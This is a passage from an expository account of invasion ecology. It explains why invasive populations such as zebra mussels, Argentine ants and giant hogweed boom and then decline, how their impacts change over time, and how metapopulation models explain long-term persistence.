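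The result doesn't rule out adaptation, because the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. Many of the 40 species may never have been abundant enough to affect the evolution of their neighbours, and the experiment did not test whether herbivores or soil organisms had adapted. One or two of the European species could also have adapted without changing the effect of the whole community. Still, the experiment found no increase in competition across a much longer range of residence times than the meta-analysis covered, and the meta-analysis suggests that any increase takes centuries. Together they give little reason to expect native competitors to make a typical plant invader decline within a human lifetime, although particular native species sometimes adapt much faster.

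Brendel and colleagues found that species with small seeds multiplied fastest when grown alone, probably because a plant can make more small seeds than large ones. Among established perennials, however, species with large seeds tended to do better. A plant that spreads quickly over open ground may therefore do badly once stronger competitors arrive.

### Quagga mussels replace zebra mussels

A trade-off between spreading and competing may explain why one invader often replaces another. Zebra mussels spread more readily than their close relatives, quagga mussels (*Dreissena rostriformis*), and usually reach a lake first. Their population booms, then declines after quagga mussels arrive a few years later, because quaggas are usually the stronger competitors. Strayer and colleagues cite similar replacements among plants, insects, crustaceans and rats.

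A standard model shows how deep such a decline can be. Let Q be the share of sites that quaggas occupy and Z the share that only zebra mussels occupy. Quaggas colonise sites at a rate q, zebra mussels at a rate z, and occupied sites lose all their mussels at a rate u, perhaps because they dry out. If quaggas take over any site they reach, then

dQ/dt = qQ(1 − Q) − uQ

dZ/dt = zZ(1 − Q − Z) − uZ − qQZ

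The last term counts the sites that zebra mussels lose to quaggas. If u is 0.1 per year, q is 0.3 and z is 1.2, zebra mussels spread four times as fast as quaggas and would occupy 92 per cent of the sites on their own. Once quaggas have spread, they occupy 67 per cent of the sites and zebra mussels occupy only 8 per cent, a bust of about 91 per cent for zebra mussels.

In the model, zebra mussels survive only if their colonization rate, z, is greater than q²/u, where q is the quaggas' colonization rate and u is the rate at which occupied sites empty. With the values used here, that threshold is 0.9. Zebra mussels persist by reaching empty sites before the quaggas do. If sites emptied half as often, the threshold would be 1.8 and the zebra mussels would disappear. A fast-spreading invader is therefore most likely to persist alongside a later competitor where floods, droughts or people keep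 clearing new ground.

Strayer and colleagues report that quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels in much of the Great Lakes, greatly increasing the total number of mussels and their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. Quaggas can live on soft mud in deep, cold water, which zebra mussels hardly use. Counting only zebra mussels would make a growing invasion look like a bust.

The food model from the section on overshoot suggests another reason to expect little relief. In that model, each consumer needs a certain level of food to maintain its numbers. If two species eat the same food, the one that needs the lower level displaces the other by keeping food too scarce for it.

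Suppose the first invader needs half the maximum food stock to maintain itself and the second needs only a fifth. If the second needs less because its death rate is lower, the long-run number of invaders rises by 60 per cent. If it needs less because its attack rate is higher, the number falls by 36 per cent. But in both cases the food drops from a half to a fifth of its maximum, so native animals that depend on it are worse off. The replacement would help them only if the second invader ate something else or did less damage in some other way.

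Strayer and colleagues suggest that if good dispersers are generally poor competitors, frequent introductions should often cause early invaders to go bust. Some species may escape this trade-off, however. Brendel and colleagues point out that animals can carry large seeds over long distances, and that small-seeded plants may compete well if they poison their neighbours or change the soil. An invader that both spreads quickly and competes well could arrive early and remain dominant after later invaders appear.

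## Collapses without a settled cause

Food shortage, disease, native adaptation and later invaders can all make an invasive population decline, but ecologists seldom know which one is responsible. Of the 56 papers on boom-bust dynamics that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, 16 demonstrated a cause, 35 only proposed one and five gave none. Even fewer may have explained a decline that happened without human intervention, because the cause most often supported by evidence was human control.

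### What would count as a demonstration

Finding a disease in a declining population doesn't show that it caused the decline. Growing populations might carry it too, or it might be killing animals that hunger had already weakened. To make a convincing case, researchers would need to show that the disease spread before numbers fell, that it changed births or deaths enough to explain the decline, and that similar populations without it did not decline. An experiment provides stronger evidence, which is why the deliberate infection of tawny crazy ants was so informative. Few researchers can repeat this approach, since large field experiments with invaders may be unethical or illegal.

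Klein had bones to examine on St Matthew Island, but evidence of what caused a collapse can also disappear before anyone looks for it. In 1857 William Binney released about a hundred European snails in a garden in Burlington, New Jersey, and by 1869 the town was full of them. They were still abundant in places in the early 1930s. In *Cepaea nemoralis in Burlington, New Jersey, USA*, Örstan and Cameron (2015) describe a search of 12 places in 2013 and 2014 that found six live snails and hardly any old shells. They infer from the lack of shells that the crash happened long ago, but they can't say why it happened.

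### Argentine ants in New Zealand

Argentine ants were found in Auckland in 1990 and then spread widely around New Zealand. About two decades later, in the survey mentioned earlier, Meghan Cooling and colleagues found that the ants had disappeared from 40 per cent of 150 infested sites. According to Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests across several hectares to one or two nests. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, a thesis on the same populations, gives a mean survival time of 14.1 years (95 per cent confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3). The invasion was only about 21 years old, so the survey could not show how long the most persistent populations last.

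In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), the ecologist Darren Ward disputed the result. He pointed out that nests often move, that householders and pest controllers had already removed the ants from some sites, and that current search methods had only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants.

The last objection is serious, because if that chance applied to this survey and all 150 sites still had ants, the searchers would have missed them at 60 to 75 sites. Poor detection could therefore account for all 60 sites where they found none. But it doesn't explain why so many of the populations they did find were tiny. The thesis also reports that ant communities at formerly invaded sites in Auckland were indistinguishable from those at sites the Argentine ant had never invaded, which would be surprising if it were still there in large numbers.

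The decline is therefore probably real, but the local extinction rate may be below 40 per cent, since one or two nests are easy to miss. The rate of unaided extinction could be lower still, because pest control may have cleared some sites. If people had removed the ants from 20 of the 60 empty sites and from none of the others, the ants would have disappeared unaided from 40 of the remaining 130 sites, or 31 per cent.

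### Rival explanations for the ants

Ecologists have reported collapses or substantial declines in nearly all the major invasive ants, including yellow crazy ants, big-headed ants and red imported fire ants. Disease is a popular explanation. According to the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand*, Cooling's team suspected a virus or other pathogen, partly because the ants are so genetically similar.

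In *Different bacterial and viral pathogens trigger distinct immune responses in a globally invasive ant*, Lester, Buick and colleagues (2019) found evidence of 17 viruses in New Zealand's Argentine ants. One virus occurred in 49 of 52 samples, so its presence alone can't explain why some populations vanished and others didn't. The amount of virus might explain it, because the most heavily infected sample contained nearly 17 million times as much as the least infected. The ants' immune systems responded strongly to this virus, but whether infection can make a population collapse "remains to be determined".

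In *Variable viral loads and immune response in an invasive ant's native and introduced ranges*, Felden, Baty and colleagues (2024) compared ants from Argentina with ants from California, France, Australia and New Zealand. High viral loads were common in the introduced populations. If high loads were enough to cause a collapse, collapses like New Zealand's should also have occurred in the other three regions, but ecologists haven't reported any on that scale there. No study has followed viral loads in the same populations before and during a decline.

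Four populations of yellow crazy ants in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, shrank and three disappeared. *Population dynamics and pathogens of the invasive yellow crazy ant (Anoplolepis gracilipes)*, a later thesis, compares queens from populations at low, medium and high density. Dark nodules, a sign that the immune system had responded to an infection, were present in 23 per cent of the queens. Those queens had 22 per cent fewer egg cells per ovary, which amounts to a loss of only about 5 per cent across all queens. The nodules were also unrelated to population density. Whatever caused them is therefore unlikely to have caused the declines, though the thesis doesn't rule out every virus.

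There is some evidence that climate affects how long invasive populations last. New Zealand's Argentine ants survived longer at warmer, drier sites, but only by a few years. Among occupied sites, neither temperature nor rainfall predicted how abundant the ants were. A cool, wet site was presumably also cool and wet when the ants first flourished there, so climate might explain why some populations die out sooner than others, but not why they boom first. Changes in weather are a more plausible cause. In *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile*, Angulo, Guénard and colleagues cite a population in northern California that retreated after an extreme four-year drought.

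The evidence for food shortage has weakened. Argentine ants had seemed to eat less animal prey the longer they occupied a site, which researchers inferred from nitrogen isotopes in the ants' bodies. Angulo and colleagues report that when researchers returned to the same invasion eight years later, the isotope measure had risen again. The shift in diet may have been temporary, or the diet may fluctuate over long periods.

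Competitors can also push Argentine ants back. In the United States, the Asian needle ant, another invader, may displace them because it is active for more of the year. At Jasper Ridge in California, Gordon and Heller have been studying how a native species, the winter ant, displaces them. To explain the New Zealand collapses by competition, researchers would need to find a strong competitor at dozens of separate sites.

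### When the original cause has gone

Another proposal is that a decline can feed on itself. Invasive ants often win by numbers, and a sparse population may be worse at defending its nests and holding on to food. Lower growth per individual at low numbers is called an Allee effect. If it is strong, there is a threshold, A, below which the population shrinks. A simple version is

dN/dt = r(N − A)(1 − N/K)

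Suppose a site can support 1,000 nests, A is 50 and r is 0.7 per year. If a bad winter leaves 60 nests, the population recovers to 900 in about ten years. If it leaves 40, the last nest disappears in a little over two years, even if every later winter is mild. An ecologist who arrives in the third year will find ordinary weather and no ants, and may find no trace of what started the decline.

This would help explain why so many collapses seem mysterious. But these ants also start new populations from small groups that people carry by accident, so low numbers can't always be fatal. The New Zealand populations with only one or two nests would be a good test of the idea, because if the Allee effect is strong, most of them should soon vanish without any further setback.

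A threshold can also involve several species. Strayer and colleagues mention Wisconsin lakes where dominance shifts between the invasive rusty crayfish and native sunfish. In a system with two stable states, a brief disturbance can end the invader's dominance, and the invader may not recover even if the disturbance is reversed.

### Low genetic diversity

Many invasions start from a few individuals, and some plants and animals can invade from a single one. If nearly all the descendants have the same genes, a new disease or extreme season that kills one may kill them all.

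Suppose each genotype has a 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable to a new disease, which kills every vulnerable individual. A population that is a single clone has a 10 per cent chance of dying out and a 90 per cent chance of losing nobody. A population of ten equally common genotypes with independent vulnerabilities also loses 10 per cent of its members on average, but its chance of dying out is one in ten billion. Uniformity therefore makes total collapse far more likely, yet most uniform populations survive any particular disease. (In reality, disease may also spread faster among similar hosts.)

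Inbreeding can also cause a collapse, but more slowly. When relatives breed, more of their offspring inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Natural selection against the weakest offspring can delay the damage, so a population may grow well for years before its fertility or survival drops. New arrivals usually help by adding genetic variety, but if they come from a very different source, interbreeding can break up sets of genes that work well together. That harm may also take many generations to appear. Strayer and colleagues present these effects as possible in principle.

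Their one example of an actual decline is a European blackberry in Australia that can set seed without fertilisation. Researchers believed, but had not shown, that its low genetic diversity contributed to the decline.

Many invasive species have spread widely despite having little genetic variety. Japanese knotweed spread across Britain as a single clone, and the New Zealand mud snail has invaded other continents with females that reproduce without males. Argentine ants are another example. Angulo and colleagues describe one supercolony that spans several continents, and the species is still expanding after more than 165 years outside its native range. New Zealand's Argentine ants might still be unusually vulnerable because they descend from Australian ants, which came from Europe, and each move may have reduced their genetic variety. Comparing the genes of ants collected before the collapses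 with those of ants from populations that survived could test this.

### Snails, crayfish and pondweed

Many introduced colonies of the giant African snail have grown, levelled off and then declined. Örstan and Cameron list bacterial infection, predation, low genetic diversity and food shortage as proposed but unproven causes. Simberloff and Gibbons think disease may be what directly kills the snails. Hunger or crowding could still determine when they die, much as the loss of lichen probably made a hard winter deadlier for the reindeer. On some islands, people released predatory snails that wiped out native species, so later declines in giant African snails there may not have been spontaneous.

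The collapses of signal crayfish in Swedish lakes are better documented. Sandström and colleagues (2014) tested for a lasting shift in numbers instead of relying only on the drop from the peak. The cause is less clear. It may be food depletion, discussed earlier, but the crayfish also carry crayfish plague, which they usually survive, and people catch them to eat. Strayer and colleagues cite Finnish signal crayfish as an example of an overharvested invader.

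Food shortage should slow the crayfish's growth before their numbers fall, whereas overharvesting should not reduce numbers in lakes where nobody fishes. Either could leave the survivors more vulnerable to disease, so there may be no single cause.

Explanations for Canadian pondweed's decline in Britain are easier to rule out than to confirm. Later booms in Loch Leven and in new gravel pits show that the clone had not lost its vigour through reproducing without seed. Competition from Nuttall's waterweed can't explain the original decline, because that species reached Britain only in the 1960s, about a century too late.

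A nationwide change in the weather doesn't explain the declines well either, because the pondweed declined at different sites at different times. The repeated pattern suggests a gradual local change after the plant arrives, such as the mud losing a nutrient or the plant gaining enemies. Simberloff and Gibbons still classed these collapses as unexplained. A useful experiment would be to plant vigorous shoots in a pond where the weed has declined, some in the old mud and some in fresh mud. If only those in fresh mud flourished, the cause would probably be in the old mud.

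### Declines that only look spontaneous

A population can also decline for reasons that have little to do with its being introduced. Many introduced plants do best on recently disturbed ground. They boom when a farmer abandons a field, then dwindle as taller plants grow up and shade them. Native pioneer plants do the same. If fires, floods or ploughs keep opening new ground elsewhere, the invader may not decline across the region. Clearing part of the old field again would be a simple test of whether succession caused the decline, since the invader should then quickly return.

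Climate change can make a place unsuitable for a species that thrived there when it arrived. Strayer and colleagues expect it to cause many declines among introduced species, as it does among native ones. Gradual warming can cause an abrupt population decline if survival drops sharply above a certain temperature, and they cite a mass die-off of zebra mussels in hot water as an example of such a threshold. When native species with similar tolerances decline at the same time, climate is a more likely explanation than anything specific to the invasion.

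Human control can make the cause of a decline hard to identify. If nobody recorded the trapping or poisoning, a decline may look spontaneous, and the population may rebound when the work stops. Managers who start poisoning ants in the fourteenth year of an infestation may also credit the poison with a collapse that would have happened anyway. Control often fails, too, and fifteen years of fishing for introduced lake trout in Yellowstone Lake did not produce a bust. To separate the effect of control from an unaided decline, managers need to leave some comparable sites untreated and keep counting there, but they are understandably reluctant to do this while an invader is spreading.

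## Whether an invader does less harm as time passes

Even when nobody knows why an invasive population declined, people usually expect the decline to bring some relief. How much it brings depends on more than numbers. In 1999 Ingrid Parker and colleagues proposed a formula for an invader's total impact, I, which the National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) sets out as

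I = R × A × E

R is the area the invader occupies, A is its abundance per unit area, and E is the effect of each individual or tonne. Multiplying A by E gives the harm in a typical occupied place.

### Local harm and total harm

Suppose a weed occupied 10 square kilometres of grassland in 1990, at 500 tonnes per square kilometre, and each tonne reduced the growth of native plants by 0.4 tonnes a year. The native plants then lost 200 tonnes of growth per square kilometre each year, or 2,000 tonnes in all. By 2020 the weed is half as dense and the native plants have adapted, so each tonne of weed does half as much harm. The annual loss per square kilometre has fallen by 75 per cent, to 50 tonnes, and landowners who have had the weed since 1990 would rightly say that it has become less of a problem. But the weed now occupies 100 square kilometres, so the total annual loss has risen to 5,000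 tonnes.

When three quantities are multiplied, their yearly growth rates add up:

(1/I)dI/dt = (1/R)dR/dt + (1/A)dA/dt + (1/E)dE/dt

In the example, the range, R, grows by about 7.7 per cent a year while A and E each shrink by 2.3 per cent, so total harm grows by about 3.1 per cent. Total harm would start to fall once R grew by less than 4.6 per cent a year. Most studies of how impact changes measure harm at particular sites, which covers A and E but leaves out R.

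E is harder to measure than the other two, and it differs for every native species and process the invader affects. Haubrock and colleagues caution in their review of impacts that no single kind of impact can represent the others.

The formula is also too simple if E changes with the invader's density. In *Long‐term research reveals multiple relationships between the abundance and impacts*, Strayer, Solomon and colleagues (2018) found that most impacts of mussels in the Hudson River followed a roughly negative exponential curve, so the first mussels did more harm than later ones. If a dense invader removes 90 per cent of its prey, half as many invaders would still remove 68 per cent on a curve of that shape. After a bust of 90 per cent, the survivors would remove 21 per cent, compared with the 9 per cent that a proportional relationship would predict.

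### Giant hogweed and the trouble with old sites

Giant hogweed (*Heracleum mantegazzianum*) is a very tall plant from the Caucasus that shades out its neighbours. It came to what is now the Czech Republic as an ornamental in 1863 and began to invade grasslands in the mid-twentieth century, when people stopped managing them. In *The impact of an invasive plant changes over time*, Dostál, Müllerová and colleagues (2013) used old aerial photographs to date the plant's arrival at 24 grassland sites, which it had occupied for 11 to 48 years.

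Hogweed covered less ground the longer it had been at a site. Invaded grassland had about ten fewer native species on average than uninvaded grassland, but the number of native species and their total growth tended to recover after about 30 years.

This is among the best evidence that an invader's impact can fade, but Dostál and colleagues compared old sites with new ones instead of following the same meadows over time. Such a comparison can show a trend where none exists. Suppose a weed always removes five species from a meadow, however long it has been there. It first invades roadside meadows, which had 15 species, and decades later reaches hill meadows, which had 25. An ecologist who surveys both will find 10 species at the old sites and 20 at the new ones, and may conclude that the harm grows with time. If the weed had reached the hill meadows first, the harm would seem to fade.

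Old sites are also a biased sample if researchers visit only those where the invader survives. *Low persistence of a monocarpic invasive plant in historical sites* reports that hogweed has disappeared from 76 per cent of the Czech sites it colonised. Leaving out those sites would make the decline look smaller than it was. But people caused some of the disappearances, and hogweed persisted at only 12.7 per cent of sites in protected areas, where control was most intense. If people also cut hogweed at some of the surviving sites, and did so more often at the older ones, the natural decline would look larger than it was.

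The hogweed study has two safeguards against these problems. The sites were close together, on average 1.3 kilometres apart, and had similar histories of management, according to *When enemies catch up* (2013), an ecology blog's account of the research. Dostál and colleagues also grew hogweed in soil from sites of different ages. It survived less often, grew less and competed less well in soil from the older sites. The difference disappeared when they sterilised the soil, according to a summary by the Department of Population Ecology at the Czech Academy of Sciences. A build-up of harmful soil organisms would explain that result more easily than past cutting would.

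The recovery may not last. According to the blog post, hogweed could increase again if its enemies became scarce along with it.

### Smaller mussels in the Hudson

Studying one site for decades avoids the problem of comparing unlike sites. Zebra mussels appeared in the Hudson River in 1991. Strayer reports in *Zebra mussels losing their grip; Hudson River ecosystem rebounding* that by the end of 1992 the mussels outweighed all the river's other animals and filtered a volume of water equal to the whole river every one to two days. Plankton declined by 50 to 90 per cent.

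The animals of the deep riverbed also declined, by 80 to 99 per cent in nearly every group. Strayer, Cid and Malcom (2010), in *Long-term changes in a population of an invasive bivalve and its effects*, report that these populations began to recover after about eight years and were approaching their old densities. Zooplankton recovered too. Yet billions of zebra mussels remained. Strayer and colleagues suggested that mussel numbers might have fallen, but the longer record described earlier shows no decline.

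The most likely explanation is that the mussels became smaller on average after mortality rose. The Cary Institute, which runs the research, found the steepest decline among the oldest and largest mussels. The whole population's filtration rate fell by 82 per cent, so if the number of mussels stayed the same, each one filtered 82 per cent less water on average. In the impact formula, that is a fall in E with no fall in A. If the researchers had measured A in tonnes instead of individuals, much of the same change would have appeared as a fall in A.

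A reduction of that size could easily turn a decline in plankton into growth. Filtering the whole river every one to two days removes drifting animals at a rate of 0.5 to 1 per day if the mussels catch every animal in the water. Cutting this by 82 per cent leaves a loss rate of 0.09 to 0.18 per day. A species that would otherwise grow at 0.3 per day shrinks at the original loss rate but grows at the reduced one.

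There is only weak evidence for the other explanation, that the native community adapted to the mussels. Strayer, Solomon and colleagues could often predict impacts much better when they accounted for the mussels' body size and filtration rate, and they found only slight signs that the river was becoming more resistant. If the river has gained little resistance, the harm could return if large mussels became common again.

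The recovery has also been uneven. Strayer and Malcom report in *Long-term responses of native bivalves (Unionidae and Sphaeriidae) to a Dreissena invasion* that by 2000, all the native mussels and clams that had been abundant before the invasion had fallen to between 0 and 35 per cent of their earlier densities. Native mussels then stabilised and even began to increase, but were still far below their earlier densities. *Has the Hudson River fish community recovered from the zebra mussel invasion* describes a marked increase in the growth of young open-water fish once their food had recovered, but no systematic change in how many there were or where they lived.

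### Lakes with one invader and lakes with two

Records from a single river make it hard to separate the effects of an invasion from those of climate, pollution and fishing, which may change over the same years. To deal with this, Karatayev, Rudstam and colleagues (2021), in *Serial invasions can disrupt the time course of ecosystem recovery*, combined records from six shallow lakes in Belarus, the Netherlands and New York that zebra mussels had invaded at different dates between 1972 and 1995. They lined up the records by years since invasion, so a hot summer or a change in the law would fall at a different point in each lake's record. A trend that the lakes shared was therefore probably due to the mussels.

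The mussels' effects were strongest within five to ten years. The water became clearer, plankton declined, and bottom-living animals and rooted plants increased. In the three lakes that had only zebra mussels, phytoplankton (tiny drifting plants) then recovered by about 50 per cent and zooplankton by about 30 per cent, while water clarity moved only about 15 per cent of the way back. Chlorophyll, another measure of phytoplankton, did not recover, so species with less chlorophyll may have replaced some of the earlier ones. The plankton may have recovered because the mussels were filtering less, as in the Hudson, or because the phytoplankton had shifted towards species that mussels can't easily eat.

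In the other three lakes, quagga mussels arrived about 14 years after the zebra mussels and replaced them. Phytoplankton did not recover, and chlorophyll fell further, partly because quaggas stay active in cold water. After quaggas took over Oneida Lake, New York, the water became clearer in early spring and late autumn, but not in the warmer months. Karatayev and Burlakova describe the same pattern in a later version of the study with seven lakes, four of which had quaggas.

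In Lukomskoe, one of the Belarusian lakes, zebra mussel biomass was about a tenth of its peak 30 years later, and the lake had returned almost to its pre-invasion condition. This is weak evidence that a real bust brings a full recovery, because a fish hatchery had been adding nutrients and depleting the oxygen, which probably killed the mussels. Extra nutrients also feed phytoplankton, so pollution may partly explain why the lake became cloudy again. Karatayev and colleagues sensibly left those years out of their analysis.

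### Rivers that get worse after five years

Native animals in European rivers seem to follow a different course. In *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities to biological invasions*, Soto, Macêdo and colleagues (2024) used 224 long-term records of insects, snails, crustaceans and other small river animals from 12 countries. For each site, they compared the native community before the first record of an introduced species with the community in the next five years and in all later years.

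They measured the differences with g, which expresses a change as a fraction of the standard deviation and which Sheppard and colleagues also used for biotic resistance. The average was +0.08 in the first five years and −0.052 afterwards, with confidence intervals that just excluded zero in the later period. If the number of native species at a site had a standard deviation of five, these figures would mean a gain of 0.4 species followed by a net loss of about a quarter of a species. Both average changes are tiny, possibly because introduced species made up only about 2 per cent of these communities on average.

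The later loss may also be mostly in the variety of what the animals do, such as how they feed, rather than in the number of animals or species. For abundance and species richness together, the early effect was +0.096 and the late term was −0.106. For functional diversity, meaning the range and balance of ecological roles, they were +0.025 and −0.191. The late terms appear to be changes from the early period rather than from before the invasion. If so, abundance and richness ended almost where they had started, at about −0.01, while functional diversity ended at about −0.17.

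Soto and colleagues had no comparison group of uninvaded rivers, so they can't rule out other causes. Cleaner water could have caused the early gains, and warming or new pollution could have caused the later losses. About half the sites also had more than one introduced species, and a second invader may do more harm than the first, as the quagga mussels did.

These results may be consistent with those from the lakes. The late period covers all years from year 6 onward, and so begins close to when zebra mussels had their strongest effects. A river that was badly harmed from year 6 to year 12 and had recovered by year 20 could still have a negative average for the late period. Researchers would need to subdivide that period to detect such a recovery, but many of the records are too short.

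### Plants that keep losing ground

The broadest evidence on land comes from *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 775 studies and 2,223 effect sizes. Invasive plants consistently reduced native plant diversity, and the loss was larger where the invader had been present longer. But effects on the physical and chemical properties of soil tended to weaken with time. *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (University of Bern, 2025) gives shifts in soil carbon and nutrients as examples of effects that often fade.

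This is strong evidence against the idea that invaders generally become harmless, but it probably comes more from comparing invasions of different ages than from measuring the same invasions repeatedly. Older and newer invasions may involve different species and places. The opposite trends in plants and soil help address this problem, because if older invasions simply involved more harmful species, we might expect their effects on the soil to be larger as well.

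Losses of native plants can build up slowly because many plants survive for years as seeds in the soil. Himalayan balsam (*Impatiens glandulifera*) seems to do little harm to plant diversity in the short term. But *Impacts of the Invasive Impatiens glandulifera* reports that after about ten years of repeated invasion, diversity was 25 per cent lower among the growing plants and 30 per cent lower among the buried seeds, a loss that a survey in the second or third year would mostly have missed.

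Smooth brome (*Bromus inermis*), a Eurasian grass that farmers brought to Canada for fodder in the late 1800s, is a useful contrast to hogweed. Holden, Salimbayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Vegetative growth drives the negative effects of an invasive species*, studied it at two ranches in Alberta, where it was advancing into native grassland. They laid out lines of small plots running from invaded into uninvaded ground, and used 136 plots for which they could estimate when brome had arrived. The oldest invasion was about 22 years old. Plots on the same line were only metres apart, so they were probably more alike before the invasion than sites in different meadows would have been.

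The longer brome had occupied a plot, the fewer other plant species grew there and the less those plants weighed. Dead brome leaves had also piled up, which reduced diversity further.

To find out whether soil organisms were beginning to hold brome back, Holden and colleagues measured its soil feedback in pots, using a little soil from each plot:

feedback = ln(growth with live soil / growth with sterilised soil)

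A plant that reaches 8 grams with live soil and 10 grams with sterilised soil has a feedback of −0.22. Brome's feedback, unlike hogweed's, did not become more negative in soil from older plots, and plots with more negative feedbacks did not have less brome.

The dates are rough because Holden and colleagues estimated many of them from brome's rate of spread. They also left out six lines that brome had covered completely. There is little reason to expect brome to follow the same schedule as hogweed, because hogweed was already becoming sparser before the native plants recovered, while brome kept building up. If it did, native plants would not recover until about year 30, which is later than the study could show.

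### What gets published

Publication bias makes all of these averages less certain. Researchers and journals tend to prefer clear effects, so small studies that find none may stay unpublished. Suppose an invader has no effect, many small teams estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations, and only those that find statistically significant harm publish. The average harm in the published studies will then be about 1.2 standard deviations, entirely due to chance.

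A common check for missing results is to plot each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average. If they mostly lie on one side, some results may be missing, although real differences among studies can produce the same pattern. Soto and colleagues found slight asymmetry in the river data (P = 0.045). Thakur and colleagues found evidence of bias in the studies of greenhouse gases, so they advise caution about their finding that invasions increase emissions.

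Bias can also create a false trend over time if it affects young and old invasions differently. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, ecologists do most of their studies soon after a species arrives, when interest is highest. If many of these are small studies that get published only when they find harm, new invasions will look worse than they are and harm will seem to fade. The opposite could happen if ecologists return to old invasions mainly where the invader is still a nuisance.

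### Which harms fade and which grow

An invader's effects on plankton and several soil properties often fade, though usually only in part. The plankton may not recover if a stronger competitor replaces the first invader. Losses of native plant diversity tend to grow with time. They can reverse, as they apparently did under hogweed after about 30 years, but nobody knows how often that happens. Small native river animals seem to fare slightly worse after the first five years, and it is unclear whether they recover later.

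It is also unknown how greenhouse gas emissions change over time. The same is true of most harm done by invasive animals on land, because more than three-quarters of the studies that Thakur and colleagues assembled were about plants. For most invaders, nobody has measured range, abundance and effect per individual together for long enough to tell whether total harm is rising or falling.

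## What lets some invaders persist for centuries

Many invaders have persisted for centuries. House mice have lived on some subantarctic islands for centuries, and ship rats on some Mediterranean islands for about two thousand years. The common poppy came to northern Europe with early farmers and still grows around fields there. A species can persist this long even if none of its local populations does.

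### Many short-lived populations

In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins described how a species can survive in a region although it keeps dying out locally. His equation follows p, the share of suitable sites that the species occupies:

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Colonists come from occupied sites and can only settle empty ones, so gains depend on both p and 1 − p. The colonisation rate, c, measures how readily this happens, and e is the rate at which local populations die out. The equation assumes that all sites are alike and equally easy to reach, as Robledo and Bustamante (2025) explain in *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model to time varying colonization and extinction rates*. If c is no larger than e, the species disappears. If c is larger, p settles at

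p = 1 − e/c

This is the logistic equation again, with sites in place of individuals. The growth rate is c − e and the carrying capacity is 1 − e/c.

Suppose a water plant can live in 100 ponds, e is 0.1 per year and c is 0.25. A local population then lasts ten years on average, and the plant settles in 60 of the ponds. About six populations die out every year and colonists start about six new ones. After fifty years, probably none of the original 60 populations has survived without a break. Someone who watched only one pond would see the plant arrive, flourish and vanish, and would wait nearly seven years on average for it to come back. (A computer that someone has cleaned can be reinfected in much the same way.)

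Some invasive snails in Guadeloupe seem able to persist, though for different reasons. *Metapopulation dynamics of multiple species in a heterogeneous landscape* (Pantel, Lamy and colleagues, 2022) used yearly surveys of 278 ponds, streams and swamps from 2001 to 2015 to estimate colonisation and extinction rates for 27 kinds of freshwater mollusc, allowing for snails that the searchers had missed. One invader, *Biomphalaria kuhniana*, often died out at individual sites, but it colonised others fast enough that the model predicted with high confidence that it would persist. The giant ramshorn snail, also introduced, should persist because it seldom dies out where it has settled.

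Colonisation and extinction rates vary from year to year, but a run of bad years does not necessarily end an invasion. Robledo and Bustamante show that if the rates rise and fall in a repeating pattern, the species persists as long as colonisation exceeds extinction on average.

The number of sites also strongly affects how long an invader persists. *Metapopulation dynamics on the brink of extinction* (2011) points out that with a limited number of sites, the balance is never permanent, because all the local populations will eventually die out together by chance. If colonisation and extinction happen at random at the rates in the pond example, a plant that starts in three of five ponds lasts about 60 years on average, while one that starts in 12 of 20 ponds lasts about 4,000 years. These figures assume that each population dies out independently. A drought or disease that hit all 20 ponds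 in the same year could end the invasion at once.

### Features that help an invader last

A broad diet protects an invader against food shortage. Cats lived on Macquarie Island, south of Australia, for 60 years with little effect on its native birds until people introduced rabbits. The extra food supported more cats, which wiped out two native bird species, according to *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021). Without rabbits, the cats would have run short of food as the birds declined.

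Dormant seeds and eggs allow a population to survive years in which every adult dies. Spear and colleagues give the example of St John's wort in southeastern Australia, which surged when unusually heavy rain caused seeds dormant in the soil to germinate. Some seeds are far too short-lived for this. In *Long-term survival in soil of seed of the invasive herbaceous plant*, Moravcová, Pyšek and colleagues (2018) class giant hogweed's seeds as only briefly persistent. According to a summary by the plant protection organisation EPPO, 8.8 per cent of buried seeds were still viable after one year, 1.2 per cent after three and 0.1 per cent after seven. If a stand left 10,000 seeds in the soil, about ten would be alive seven years later. That might be enough to restart the stand after a few years of cutting, but not after several decades of shade.

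An invader that grows clonally can recover from a single survivor. The reindeer on St Matthew Island probably died out because they had no fertile male, but a plant that regrows from fragments doesn't need a mate. Japanese knotweed reached Britain in the nineteenth century and spread as one female clone, mostly from pieces of underground stem that people moved with soil or floods carried downstream. Canadian pondweed also spread from fragments, yet it collapsed in much of Britain. Pantel and colleagues studied six clones of one introduced snail, *Melanoides tuberculata*, and their model weakly favoured persistence for four and extinction for two.

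The faster a population can grow, the more extra mortality it can withstand. The St Matthew reindeer increased by about 34 per cent a year in good conditions, so killing slightly more than a quarter of them every year would have made the herd shrink. A population that can multiply tenfold in a year can lose 90 per cent of its members each year without shrinking. Fast breeding kept zebra mussels in the Hudson as numerous as before when nearly all of them were dying each year, and it also helps Australia's rabbits rebuild their numbers between epidemics.

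People provide many invaders with freshly disturbed ground, food and transport. Botanists call plants that people brought to Europe before about 1500 archaeophytes, and many are farmland weeds. Corn cockle lasted for centuries because its seeds ripened with the grain, so farmers harvested them and sowed them again with the next crop. It nearly disappeared from British fields in the twentieth century, after farmers began to sow cleaner seed. A species that depends on people can therefore persist for centuries and then decline within decades when their practices change.

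Repeated introduction can maintain a species that would otherwise die out. If colonists keep coming from outside and reach each empty site at a rate m, the share of occupied sites settles at

m/(m + e)

For constant colonisation, *Evidence That Metapopulation Dynamics Maintain a Species' Range Limit* gives the equilibrium share of occupied sites as m/(m + e), where m is the rate at which empty sites are colonised and e is the rate at which local populations go extinct. Unlike Levins's equation, this formula has no threshold below which the species dies out. If m is 0.05 and e is 0.1, the species occupies a third of the sites indefinitely, even if its local populations send out no colonists.

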